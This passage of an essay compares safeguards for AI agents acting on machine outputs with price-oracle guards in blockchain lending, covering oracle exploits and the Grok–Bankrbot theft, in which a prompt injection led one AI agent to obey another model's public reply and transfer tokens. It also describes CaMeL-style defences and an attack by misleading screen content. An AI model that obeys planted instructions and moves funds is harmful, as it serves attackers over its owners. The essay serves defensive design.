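# Guarding AI agents that act on other machines' outputs, with lessons from blockchain oracles

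## What it means for a machine to act on another machine's output

Many automated systems act on the output of another automated system without a person reading it first. The system that supplies the output is the producer, and the system that acts on it is the consumer. A consumer can be a lending program that sells a borrower's assets when a price feed reports a fall. It can also be an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as giving answers and is usually built on a large language model. An agent might, for example, install code that another model wrote. Either way, the consumer will act on the producer's mistake unless some rule stops it. Such a rule is a guard, and it may check, delay, combine or limit inputs, or limit the action that follows.

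Blockchains are a good place to study the arrangement, because programs there have moved real money on machine-supplied prices for years.

### From an exchange to a forced sale

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain together. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that can hold and move assets and runs exactly as written. Every node runs the same contract and must get the same result, so a contract can't look up a figure on the web as ordinary software often does. *Oracles*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, explains that if one node ran a contract and got 3 while another got 7, the nodes could no longer agree on what the ledger contains.

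An oracle is a service that gets around this by fetching outside data, usually prices, and writing it to the ledger, so that all nodes read the same stored figure. The nodes then agree on which number to use, but their agreement doesn't show that the number is right.

Chainlink (2022), a large supplier of oracles, describes how a price, such as that of ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, reaches the ledger. Trades on exchanges generate raw prices. Data firms collect these, average them with more weight on the busier exchanges, and filter out anomalies such as flash crashes. The oracle's nodes, run by independent operators, each query several data firms and keep the median answer. At least two thirds of the nodes must contribute their medians to a single signed report, and a contract on the ledger stores the median of those contributions.

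Each write to the ledger incurs a fee, so the oracle does not write continuously. Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model* describes two conditions, and the feed updates when either is met. The update trigger is a set percentage by which the outside price must have moved from the stored one. The heartbeat is the longest time the feed may go without a new value. A feed with a 0.5% trigger can therefore be about $10 off a true price of $2,000 while working as intended.

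Lending contracts are among the main consumers of these prices. Aave, the largest of the blockchain lending protocols, held $16.36 billion of assets on 10 November 2026 and had $11.89 billion out in loans, according to EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026). Depositors supply crypto assets to a pool and earn interest; borrowers draw on it. The borrowers are anonymous and the assets volatile, so, as Sadeghi and Feinstein (2026), in *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*, explain, the protocols demand collateral worth more than the loan. ("DeFi" is decentralised finance, the trade's name for lending and exchange by smart contract.) The contract tracks each loan with one ratio:

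health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that the protocol counts. Aave's governing body sets a threshold for each asset. When the health factor falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan by forcing a sale of the collateral.

Suppose a borrower posts 10 ETH at $2,000 each, with a threshold of 0.8 and a debt of $15,000. The health factor is 20,000 × 0.8 ÷ 15,000, or 1.067. It falls to exactly 1 if ether drops 6.25%, to $1,875. A loan at exactly 1 still counts as healthy, according to the documentation of Morpho, another lending protocol, so liquidation requires a price just below that. But the contract calculates the health factor from the reported price alone. If ether still trades at $2,000 and the oracle reports $1,860, the health factor is 0.992, and a sound loan can be liquidated.

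A loan can withstand a price that is too low by up to 1 − 1/(health factor). Aave's *Health Factor* gives the example of a more cautious borrower, who owes $6,000 against $10,000 of ether at the same threshold. That loan has a health factor of 1.333, so it can withstand a price up to 25% too low.

In the sale, an outsider called the liquidator repays some or all of the debt and takes collateral of equal value plus a bonus. The bonus is often 5–10%, according to *From Risk to Rescue* (2026), a paper about an AI agent meant to save borrowers from liquidation. Except for small positions, Aave lets the liquidator repay up to half of the debt while the health factor is above 0.95, and all of it at 0.95 or below. In the example, at the false price of $1,860 and with a 5% bonus, a liquidator can repay $7,500 and receive 4.23 ETH. The contract values that ether at $7,875, but its market value is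 about $8,470, so the borrower loses about $970 on a loan that was never in danger.

Protocols accept this risk because acting slowly costs money too. If ether really does fall below $1,500, the 10 ETH no longer cover the $15,000 loan, and the lenders bear the shortfall as bad debt. Paying a 5% bonus raises the minimum price to about $1,575. A full liquidation has to happen between $1,875 and that minimum, and in a crash the price can cross the gap quickly.

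Bots carry out most liquidations. Aave describes a race in which bots watch loans and oracle prices and each tries to get its transaction in first, and Sadeghi and Feinstein cite an earlier measurement in which bots liquidated over 70% of eligible positions instantly. These bots are not AI agents in the current sense. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compared a register of outages at AI companies with trading records from two blockchains. On Ethereum, the number of operators releasing new trading contracts fell by about a third on the day of an eight-hour outage, so the people who write such bots evidently rely on AI tools. The bots already running kept trading as before, at least those that trade on price gaps and on other people's pending orders. Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds and the winning bots respond in milliseconds, whereas a call to a cloud language model takes several seconds. Liquidations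 therefore provide evidence about programs that apply fixed rules quickly.

### The same diagram with an AI agent in it

We can divide the loan into five stages. The same stages apply to an AI agent, such as one that maintains software and receives patches from another model.

| Stage | Lending market | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Oracle network | Model that writes a patch |
| Channel | Price stored on the ledger | Shared code repository |
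| Check | Health factor below 1? | Does the patch pass the tests? |
| Action | Bot liquidates the loan | Agent merges and deploys the patch |
| Effect | Borrower loses ether | Users run the changed software |

The check in the lending column, the health factor, tests the loan but assumes the price is correct, so the contract alone has no guard on its input. Any check on the price itself has to be added. The agent's check has a similar gap. Tests show whether the patch does what the tests cover, but not where it came from or what else it does.

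Most systems are consumers in one link and producers in another. An oracle node consumes prices from data firms and produces a price for the ledger. The agent in the table consumes a patch and produces software that other programs rely on.

Hu and Ruan (2026), in *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses*, call such a link a "cross-domain boundary", a point where a system imports an outside claim and changes its own state because of it. Their survey of 246 studies traces a growing share of modern attacks to a mismatch at these boundaries between what one system guarantees about its output and what the next system uses that output for. For example, an oracle may guarantee the current market price, but the lending contract uses that figure as the amount the collateral would fetch in a forced sale, and the two differ when the market is thin.

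The damage a bad input can do depends on the agent's authority. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) sorts agents partly by whether they only read the ledger, draft transactions, execute under delegated powers, or sign transactions on their own. An agent that only drafts transactions gives a person a chance to catch the mistake, but an agent that holds the signing key does not unless someone has built in a guard.

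### Five ways an input can fail

The kinds of failure are worth separating because a guard against one often does nothing about another.

A *false* input is wrong when the producer issues it. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* describes an asset that trades at $100 while the oracle reports $50, which leads a lending platform to liquidate sound loans even though its own code works as designed. Similarly, an agent can work as designed and still install a software library with a known flaw if a model reports that the library has none.

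*Stale* inputs were once correct but are now out of date. If ether drops from $2,000 to $1,400 while the ledger still shows $2,000, the loan above keeps its health factor of 1.067, so no bot can liquidate it, even though its collateral is worth $1,000 less than the debt. Sadeghi and Feinstein cite the collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens as the kind of crisis in which time-averaged prices may react too slowly. An agent that edits code based on last week's summary of the code base runs a similar risk, though it is harder to estimate the loss from a summary's age.

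A *misread* input is correct in the producer's terms, but the consumer takes it in the wrong unit or passes it through a wrong setting. The simplest example is reading cents as dollars. In March 2026, mismatched settings in Aave's own price system pushed a price too low. Value the Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* attributes the liquidations to this error.

Inputs can also be *unauthorised*, meaning that the sender had no right to trigger the action, even if the content is accurate. For example, the trading bot Bankrbot made a transfer in response to a post by the chatbot Grok. On a blockchain, whoever can sign with the cryptographic key controls the assets. An agent that holds a key and takes requests in ordinary language weakens this control, because people without the key can try to persuade the agent to use it.

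Last, an input can be *correct but misapplied*. In Chainlink's second example, a manipulator drives the market price of a $100 asset up to $200, and the oracle accurately reports $200. At a threshold of 0.8, a loan of just under $160 against that asset now looks healthy, even though the asset would sell for only $100 without the manipulation. AI agents can make a similar mistake when nobody is manipulating the input. For example, a reviewing model correctly reports that a patch passes every test, and the deploying agent takes this to mean that the patch is safe.

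Whether an output counts as false or misapplied depends on what its producer promised. Chainlink describes an asset that trades on five exchanges, two of which carry 85% of the volume. If an oracle watches only the other three and someone manipulates those, Chainlink counts the result as an oracle failure. If someone manipulates the price across the whole market, Chainlink counts the oracle's report as accurate. This distinction favors Chainlink, which sells oracles, since it attributes losses from market-wide manipulation to the lending protocol. It still helps in choosing a guard, because wider coverage would fix the narrow feed but not a price that is distorted everywhere.

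### What prices can teach about AI outputs

Oracle failures are unusually well documented. The ledger keeps a permanent public record of every liquidation and every Chainlink report, including each node's answer and signature. For *[ARFC] Liquidation Protocol Fee Increase for WBTC, WETH, and wstETH*, a proposal on Aave's governance forum, the risk analysts LlamaRisk could measure all 14,006 liquidations on Aave's main Ethereum market from April 2025 to June 2026, in which about $1.05 billion of collateral was seized. An investigator can compare the price the contract used with the market price at that moment and see which address profited.

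Even small losses can be counted. *[ARFC] Deprecation of Low Demand Volatile Assets on Aave V3 Instances*, another forum proposal, describes a borrower who put up 38.74 ether, borrowed a token that the protocol was mispricing, and sold it at once for a profit of 17.58 ether, leaving $95,000 of bad debt. Algithami stresses that nobody can roll back a finalised transaction, so a loss of this kind remains unless someone chooses to cover it. Few companies publish comparable records of what their AI agents read and did.

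Judging a guard also requires cases in which the machines acted on true prices. On the evening of 4 December 2026, bitcoin fell about 10% in half an hour. Berkowitz (2026), in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, reported that the sell-off had forced more than 500,000 traders out of their positions across the crypto markets. EconoTimes (2026), in *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)*, reported that liquidations on Aave hit three positions involving 31,636 ETH, worth about $44.7 million, within two hours. Ether was down 12.7% on the day, about twice the fall that the loan in the worked example can absorb. A guard that rejected those prices as implausible would have made a false stop, blocking correct inputs while the collateral lost value. Chiu and Danisman (2026), in *DeFi Lending*, found that liquidations on Aave come in concentrated waves, so true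 prices are likely to look most like errors when the contract most needs to act.

The biggest obstacle to applying these lessons to AI agents is that a price is one number that can be checked against a market, while a model's output is often text with no reference value. Simple arithmetic gives the tolerable error for the loan above, 6.25%, but nobody can do that calculation for a paragraph of legal advice or a code review. It is also impossible to take the median of five code reviews, as one can with five prices.

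The gap between model outputs and oracle data is narrower in some cases. Some model outputs are just a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and code can be tested. Some oracles also answer questions that have no market price. The Ethereum guide describes oracles that settle bets on elections, and in some of these, reporters stake money on an answer and the majority view prevails. Such oracles are probably closer to AI judgements than any price feed is.

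Text, unlike a price, can also carry instructions. A report of $1,860 may be wrong, but it cannot direct the lending contract to send its funds to a stranger. A consumer built on a language model receives data and commands in the same form, so planted text can redirect it. Algithami lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the main threats to agents that handle money. Such a consumer is also less predictable than a smart contract, which gives the same result for the same input and the same ledger. A model's output can vary between runs on an identical prompt, so a test that the agent passed yesterday gives weaker assurance about how it will behave today.

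Two further differences between agents and oracles affect the size of the harm more than its mechanism. First, many agent actions are easier to undo than a blockchain transaction. A team can revert a bad patch, although it can't take back a sent email or leaked data. Second, oracles attract thieves because a wrong price can be exploited for immediate profit, so the blockchain record may over-represent attacks relative to the ordinary mistakes that agents meet in daily work. Dollar losses and failure rates from lending markets are therefore a poor guide to how much AI agents will lose. Lessons about how a guard works and fails are more likely to apply to agents, but each guard has to be considered separately.

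The simplest guards check a single input's form, range, source and authority. Others limit how far a value may move, impose delays, average values over time or set age limits. A designer can also combine several sources into one value, or limit what the consumer can do with a bad input that gets through.

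## Checking a single input for form, range, source and authority

The least demanding guards check one input without comparing it to a second source or earlier values. A consumer can check the input's form and unit, whether its size is plausible, who sent it, and whether the sender is authorized to trigger the resulting action.

### Form

A form check compares the input with a schema, which lists the fields a message must have and the type of each. An agent that asks another model about a software library can require a library name, a version number and a verdict of safe, unsafe or unknown. The agent's code then rejects a reply that is cut off or has a paragraph of advice in place of the verdict. Restricting the verdict to a fixed list also keeps planted instructions out of that field, though a free-text "comments" field in the same schema could still contain them.

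A schema can't distinguish a true verdict from a false one. Rejecting an input helps only if the consumer can continue safely without it. In the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, the company's traffic software crashed when a file from one of the company's own systems exceeded the software's size limit.

### Unit and plausible range

A number can have the right type but the wrong unit. Contracts usually store a price as a whole number with an agreed count of decimal places. With 8 decimals, one dollar is 100,000,000. A contract that expects 18 decimals reads the same figure as a ten-billionth of a dollar, and nothing in the number reveals the mistake. Aevo, a crypto options platform, mixed the two formats in December 2025, according to Weilin Li, whom Coinspeaker quotes. After an update, the oracle gave some assets' prices with 18 decimals while others, such as the dollar token USDC, still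 had 8. The vaults involved lost 32%.

The usual remedy is to send the unit with the number and have the consumer compare it with the unit it expects. This catches a mismatch between two correct labels, but not an error in the consumer's own formula, as happened at the lending protocol Moonwell in February 2026.

Moonwell accepts cbETH as collateral. This token from the exchange Coinbase represents ether that earns rewards, and because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH exchanges for about 1.12 ether. Its dollar price therefore takes one multiplication:

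cbETH price = 1.12 ETH × about $1,960 per ETH = about $2,200

On 15 February, an update to Moonwell's oracle settings went live without the second factor, the dollar price of ether. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's post-mortem, which confirms that the oracle used only the exchange rate and so reported about $1.12. The rate was accurate, but Moonwell's software treated an amount in ether as an amount in dollars.

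A borrower might have 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, as collateral for a $10,000 debt. At the false price, the collateral counts as $11.20. With a 5% bonus, a liquidator can repay about $10.67 of the debt and take all ten tokens. The borrower loses $22,000 of collateral, and about $9,989 of debt remains unsecured. Bots did this across the protocol and seized 1,096 cbETH. A recovery proposal that MEXC summarises puts the net losses of about 181 borrowers at roughly $2.68 million. Moonwell was also left with about $1.78 million of bad debt.

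Some users made the opposite trade, posting a little collateral of another kind and borrowing cbETH, which the contract now valued at $1.12 each. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, lists about $1.03 million of the bad debt as owed in cbETH. Few people borrow the same token they have posted as collateral, so this trade probably caused more than half of the bad debt, though Rekt describes only a small group of users making it.

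Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the pricing error within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped new loans but not the liquidation of old ones. To correct the price, Moonwell needed a vote and a timelock, a compulsory wait between a change's approval and its effect. No one could bypass these steps, which together took five days. Timelocks are meant to let users inspect a change and withdraw before it takes effect, but here the delay kept a known error in place. The faulty update had itself passed a vote with 99.1% in favour.

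A range check would have worked without a vote, because the contract applies it when it uses the price. A floor of $200 would have rejected $1.12 and still accepted a 90% crash in the real price. A ceiling would have helped Moonwell three months earlier, when its oracle valued one wrsETH, another token backed by ether, at 1,649,934 ether. *Explained* (Behnke, 2025) reports that the attacker took about $1 million and that the bad debt was $3.7 million.

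Such wide bounds work well against unit errors, which tend to put a value off by a factor of a thousand or a billion, but they do little against smaller errors. The loan in the previous section becomes open to liquidation when the reported price is 6.25% too low, and a range of $200 to $20,000 would pass that error every time. A range of only a few percent would block true prices on any volatile day.

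An AI agent can apply range checks to any numbers in the output it receives. An agent that pays invoices can refuse a total of $1.2 million from a supplier whose bills run from $800 to $5,000. An agent that merges patches can refuse one that deletes half the files. Most of what a text means can't be checked against a range, so these limits catch only gross errors.

### The dispute over Moonwell's AI co-author

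The faulty Moonwell update attracted attention well outside finance because its record named "Claude Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model, as co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an automatically written entry in a register of AI incidents, attributes the faulty code to the model and its human co-author. The security auditor Pashov, who helped publicise the co-author line, asked whether the error resulted from "vibe coding", letting a model write software with little review. Patrick Collins, of the security firm Cyfrin, argued that reviewers relax because AI is "really good at convincing you that your code is good".

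Others point out that people were responsible for the release and that the mistake is an old one. Rekt lists the model's edits, none of which is the price formula: a check on number types, a fix for two settings that shared an oracle, the removal of an unused import, and a test that the price is greater than zero. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy said that ordinary automated tests catch this kind of error whoever wrote the code, and that Moonwell had no test for a sensible price. Pashov also said that the human behind the AI decides and reviews. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes the code as at least partly the work of an AI tool.

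The published evidence shows that the model took part and missed the error, but not that it wrote the line with the missing multiplication. Rekt concludes that "the AI made the error", but its own list of edits doesn't support that. A second AI tool, GitHub's Copilot, reviewed all four changed files and missed the error too, as did the human reviewers. Collins's explanation, that the reviewers relaxed because the code looked tidy, is plausible but unproven. They may instead have been short of time. Protos reports that the contributor's public profile showed more than 1,000 saved changes in a week.

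The model's greater-than-zero test is a range check of a sort, but $1.12 passes it. Whoever adds a bound has to know roughly what the asset is worth. A check written from the code alone tends to test only what the code makes obvious.

### Proof of origin

The $1.12 price came from Moonwell's own oracle settings, so checking the sender would not have helped. That check matters when an outsider tries to supply the value, and the standard tool for it is a digital signature. The producer signs each message with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the key's holder signed the message and that it has not been altered since.

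Two thefts in July 2026 got past this guard in different ways. At Bonzo Lend, a lending protocol on the Hedera blockchain, the signature check itself was defective. Bonzo took the price of a small token called SAUCE from the oracle company Supra. According to Bonzo's preliminary report, as summarised in The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE and then sent Supra's contract a price about a trillion times too high, with a signature consisting entirely of zeros. Bonzo then counted the deposit, worth about $3, as trillions of dollars of collateral.

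QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) traces why it passed. Each update names the committee of signers that approved it, and Supra's verifier looks up that committee's public key. The attacker named a committee that Supra had never set up. The lookup should have failed, but it returned a key of zeros. The verifier then tested an equation which, much simplified, has this form:

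signature × fixed constant = message × public key

If the signature and the public key are both zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever the message contains. The equation therefore held, and Supra's contract stored the false price. Eight seconds later the attacker borrowed 6.63 million USDC, and ten seconds after that borrowed 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, a version of Hedera's own currency. Bonzo put the total at about $9.05 million. The false price stayed in place for about 45 minutes, until Supra's next regular update replaced it.

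Supra's post-mortem, as quoted in Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, lists three repairs, all of them form checks. The verifier now rejects unknown committees, zero-valued keys and signatures, and points that don't lie on the required mathematical curve. Supra says the check for zeros alone would have prevented the attack. Its chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, says the flaw had been publicly visible for two years and suspects, though he has offered no evidence, that an AI-assisted search found it.

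Bonzo did not check signatures itself but read whatever price Supra's contract had stored. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) concludes that a protocol which does this inherits every weakness in the oracle's verification. Outside auditors had reviewed Bonzo's own contracts, but its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, excluded third-party contracts, so Bonzo offered no reward for finding the flaw that emptied it. A price ceiling in Bonzo's own code would have stopped the loan even with Supra's verifier broken, and Bonzo could have added one without reading Supra's code.

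Ostium is an exchange where traders bet on prices with borrowed money, and a shared vault pays the winners. Its contracts accept a price if an address on an approved list has signed it. On 15 July an attacker submitted false bitcoin prices with valid signatures, which passed this check, and took $23.75 million from the vault. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) reports that Ostium found the attacker had gained access to its ordinary servers, outside the blockchain, and found no evidence of a flaw in its contract code.

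According to ledger data in defiprime's *The Ostium Exploit*, the attacker bought bitcoin at a reported price of $5,000 and closed the position near $60,000, turning a deposit of about 1,000 USDC into $11.86 million. Further rounds brought the total to $23.75 million within about five minutes. QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) notes that the contracts accepted a price signed by just one approved signer and did not limit how far that price could be from recent ones.

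A fixed range would have blocked the $5,000 bitcoin price, but an attacker who holds the key can submit a false price within the range. If Ostium had refused any price below $30,000, the attacker could still have doubled the value of a position by buying at $30,000 and closing at $60,000. The profit on each dollar of position would have fallen from $11 to $1, so the attacker would have needed a position eleven times as large, or eleven times as many rounds, to steal the same amount. That might have left time to halt trading, but the range alone would not have prevented the theft.

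In both cases, a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the key signed the value. It doesn't show how the signer arrived at the value, or even that the signer was the key's rightful owner. The same limit applies to AI outputs. A company can sign every answer its model gives so that a consumer can reject imitations, but if planted text has caused the model to give a wrong answer, the company's system will sign that answer too.

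### The right to cause the action

An input can be authentic without authorizing the action that follows. BlockSec (2026) describes a theft from a bridge, a system that moves assets between blockchains. The attacker supplied a valid proof that a certain record existed, and the bridge released the assets even though its checks had not established that this kind of record justified a payout.

The same gap lay behind the Bankrbot transfer mentioned earlier. On 4 May 2026, someone used a public reply from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make Bankrbot send money. Bankrbot, an agent run by the company Bankr, carries out crypto transactions that people request in posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account therefore had a wallet that nobody at xAI administered.

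The attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankrbot's full transfer functions, then got Grok to publish a reply containing a transfer instruction. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker, who quickly sold them. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* records that linked funds were later returned or converted, and Bankr says about 80% was returned. A group representing the token's holders disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered the money back only after the community learned his identity.

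The order to Bankrbot would have passed every earlier check in this section. It named a token, an amount and a recipient, and it came from Grok's real account. The flaw was the rule that anything this account posted could move money. Grok answers strangers in public, so they can strongly influence what it posts. The gift made matters worse by letting an outsider expand the powers of a wallet he did not own.

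BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* cites Bankr's founder as saying that an earlier version of the agent guarded against this by ignoring Grok's replies, so that one language model couldn't pass planted instructions to another. The developers lost that block when they rewrote the software, and they added a stricter one after the theft. Bankr also added a setting that disables actions triggered by replies on X. The setting is the sounder guard because it covers every reply on X, not just Grok's, but it protects only owners who switch it on.

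### Keeping text from becoming a command

A more general answer is to treat everything a model writes as data. The consumer's code extracts a few typed fields from the text and ignores the rest, and permission to act comes through a separate channel that the text can't affect. An agent that pays invoices would take the amount and account number from the supplier's email but pay only if the company's purchasing system had a matching order.

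*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that builds this separation into the agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice that a supplier emailed yesterday. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and can only fill in those two fields. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps and tracks where each value came from. Before sending the payment, the interpreter applies rules that people wrote beforehand, such as one requiring the account number to match the supplier register.

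If the email contains a hidden request to forward the user's mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. A thief's account number in the email does reach the payment step, but the rule about the register stops it there. Each such danger needs its own rule, and without one for the amount, an inflated invoice goes through.

With these protections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while an undefended agent completed 84%. That is a small loss for an agent that handles money, especially since the guarantee does not rely on a model recognising an attack. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which someone has to write and maintain. Where a rule requires the user's approval, frequent requests may lead the user to approve without reading.

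The design also suits some tasks badly. If a user tells the agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks, the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email, which it isn't allowed to do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also from 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text, once read, can't trigger a consequential action. They openly accept a similar loss of flexibility, since each design works by restricting what the agent can do.

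The approach loses more performance when the agent has to look at a screen before it knows what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 paper, applies it to agents that operate a desktop computer. The planning model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper also describes an attack that the separation doesn't stop. A hostile page can't add a step to the plan, but it can display a misleading button or message that makes the agent take the wrong branch.

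This kind of separation would not have protected Grok's wallet if Bankr had added it only to Bankrbot. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and everything else as untrusted, and Bankrbot took Grok's post as the user's request. Bankr would first have had to decide that a chatbot's public replies are not a channel for orders, a decision no software can make from the text of the post.

### A plausible, authentic answer that is wrong

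In March 2026, the mismatched settings in Aave's price system mentioned earlier undervalued wstETH, another token backed by staked ether, by about 2.85%. Value the Markets puts the resulting liquidations at about $26 million. The reported price was a positive number in the right unit, and it came from Aave's own system, which was authorized to set it. A borrower with only wstETH as collateral could be liquidated if their true health factor was below about 1.029, and borrowers who take the maximum leverage often have health factors that low.

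No fixed range could have caught this 2.85% error without also rejecting true prices, because ether sometimes falls by more than 10% in a single day. To detect the error, the contract had to compare the price with something else, such as its own earlier values or a second source.

An agent is in the same position when a reviewing model overlooks a flaw in a software library and returns the verdict "safe". The verdict fits the schema and carries a valid signature, and the agent's owner has approved installations based on that model's verdicts. The agent installs the library, and CaMeL's interpreter would allow the installation because the verdict breaks no rule.

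## Limits on how far an input may move

A consumer that compares a new value with an earlier one needs an acceptance bound, which limits how much change it will accept. The term "deviation threshold" can mean either this bound or the oracle's update trigger, which is confusing because a change that exceeds the trigger makes the oracle publish a new value, while a change that exceeds the bound makes the consumer reject it.

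### The update trigger and the acceptance bound

Chainlink's *What Is a Deviation Threshold?* uses the term for the update trigger, and so does API3, a competing supplier. Together with the heartbeat, the trigger gives this rule:

publish if |outside price − stored price| ÷ stored price ≥ trigger, or if time since last update ≥ heartbeat

For the price of ether in dollars, Chainlink's *ETH / USD* lists a 0.5% trigger on the Hedera blockchain, and PolicyLayer's *Glossary* gives a typical heartbeat of about one hour. Chainlink's *Data Feeds* shows triggers ranging from 0.25% to 2% on Ethereum alone, and its *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026) announced tighter settings for nine feeds on Arbitrum.

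The acceptance bound belongs to the consumer:

accept the new value if |new value − reference| ÷ reference ≤ bound

The reference is usually the last value the consumer accepted. If a new value fails the test, the consumer can reject it or cap it, moving only as far as the bound allows.

A 0.5% deviation threshold makes a feed publish a new price once the price has moved by that much. It doesn't limit how far the published price can jump, so the feed would publish a 40% crash at once. Chainlink notes that its contracts contain a minimum and a maximum answer but that most feeds no longer use them, and it tells developers to choose their own limits.

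Errors smaller than the trigger can persist. Suppose the nodes report $1,991 at a heartbeat while ether trades at $2,000. The correct price is 0.45% away from the stored one, so the trigger doesn't fire, and the wrong price can remain for another hour. That error is enough to liquidate a loan with a health factor of 1.004. Errors also add up when a contract multiplies two feeds, as it may for a token priced in ether. With a 0.5% trigger on each, the product can be about 1% off while both feeds work as intended.

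### Tight bounds, loose bounds and the reference

Designers usually set a bound by finding a level that true changes rarely exceeded in the past and adding a margin. The result depends heavily on the period over which they measure change. For example, ether fell 12.7% on 4 December 2026. A fall of that size from $2,000 would end at $1,746. A feed that updates at every 0.5% change, if it keeps up, would report the fall in about 27 updates, and a bound of 5% per update would accept all of them. A bound of 5% per day would stop the contract's price at $1,900, so the contract would value collateral at more than anyone would pay for it.

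Rejecting a true price can also cause the consumer to reject later ones. If ether drops to $1,746 in one jump and the contract rejects the change, its reference stays at $2,000. It compares each new price with that reference and keeps rejecting true prices until ether recovers or someone intervenes. Capping the size of each change avoids this. With a cap of 5% per update, the contract moves to $1,900, then $1,805, and reaches the true price of $1,746 on the third update.

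Loose bounds can instead let manipulated values through. Each accepted value becomes the reference for the next, so an attacker who can raise a reported price by 4.9% at a time can more than double it in fifteen steps without breaking a 5% limit.

A consumer can also reduce an input's effect without rejecting it. Amini and Feinstein (2026), in *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers*, model automated exchanges whose quoted price lies between the oracle's price and a price implied by the exchange's own stock of tokens. With equal weight on each (on a logarithmic scale), a false halving of the oracle price lowers the quote by 29%. A true halving also lowers it by only 29% until traders have changed the exchange's stock. In their model, using an oracle can reduce what the exchange loses to better-informed traders, but a sufficiently noisy or stale oracle reverses the gain.

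### Capping growth from a fixed reference

Some prices have a part that can jump and a part that can't. The dollar price of wstETH, the staked-ether token in the Aave error described above, is the price of ether multiplied by an exchange rate, as with cbETH. Ether can lose a tenth of its value in an evening. The exchange rate grows slowly, by 3–5% a year when BGD's *Correlated-asset price oracle* proposed a guard based on that difference. BGD, a software firm that then maintained much of Aave's code, left the ether price alone and limited only the rate:

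cap = reference rate × (1 + yearly growth limit × years since reference date)

rate used = the lower of the live rate and the cap

A real crash in the price of ether passes through in full because the cap doesn't apply to it. An attacker gains nothing by splitting a move into small steps, because the reference stays fixed and the allowed movement grows only with time.

For wstETH, BGD suggested a growth limit of 6–8% a year, somewhat above past growth. Chaos Labs, which then managed Aave's risk settings, calculated 8.72% from past growth and its volatility, and later raised the limit to 9.68% to add a buffer for day-to-day variation. Tokens meant to stay at one dollar have no growth to measure, so they got a fixed ceiling. Chaos Labs and Gauntlet, another risk firm, settled on 2% above a dollar for coins backed by ordinary currency and 4% for LUSD. LUSD got a higher ceiling because it had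 traded 4–5% above a dollar for long periods, and a tight ceiling would have mispriced it the whole time.

The cap loosens as its reference ages, because the cap grows at the permitted rate while the token grows at its actual, lower rate. In *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, a July 2025 proposal on Aave's forum (CAPO is the guard's acronym), Chaos Labs calculated that with 9.68% growth allowed and about 3.1% real growth, an attacker could inflate the wstETH rate by as much as 9% before reaching the cap. Refreshing the reference monthly kept that gap within about 0.7%. Each new reference had to be at least a week old, so that nobody could raise the baseline by briefly inflating the rate.

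BGD's guard limits only increases, because BGD reasoned that nothing legitimate would make such a rate jump. In the same discussion, Addison, who runs a staking company, objected that a falsely low rate would liquidate borrowers, and asked for a lower limit too. Chaos Labs and Gauntlet replied that a lower limit would have to allow for real falls, since blockchains fine stakers whose computers misbehave. BGD postponed lower limits to a later version to release the upper ones sooner. In March 2026 the guard failed by making the rate too low. A lower limit on the live rate wouldn't have prevented this, because the live rate was correct and the cap was too low.

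### The Aave incident of 10 March 2026

The July 2025 proposal would let a program refresh the references automatically. Aave calls this program a Risk Agent, though it applies fixed formulas and nothing in the published accounts suggests it used a language model. The contract limited how far each update could raise the reference rate, in case the program or its operator went wrong. The proposed limit was 5% every 14 days, but the version that went live allowed 3% every three days.

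Aave's governance switched the program on for wstETH on 10 March 2026, and its first update came about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the update took effect one block after submission, with no human review.

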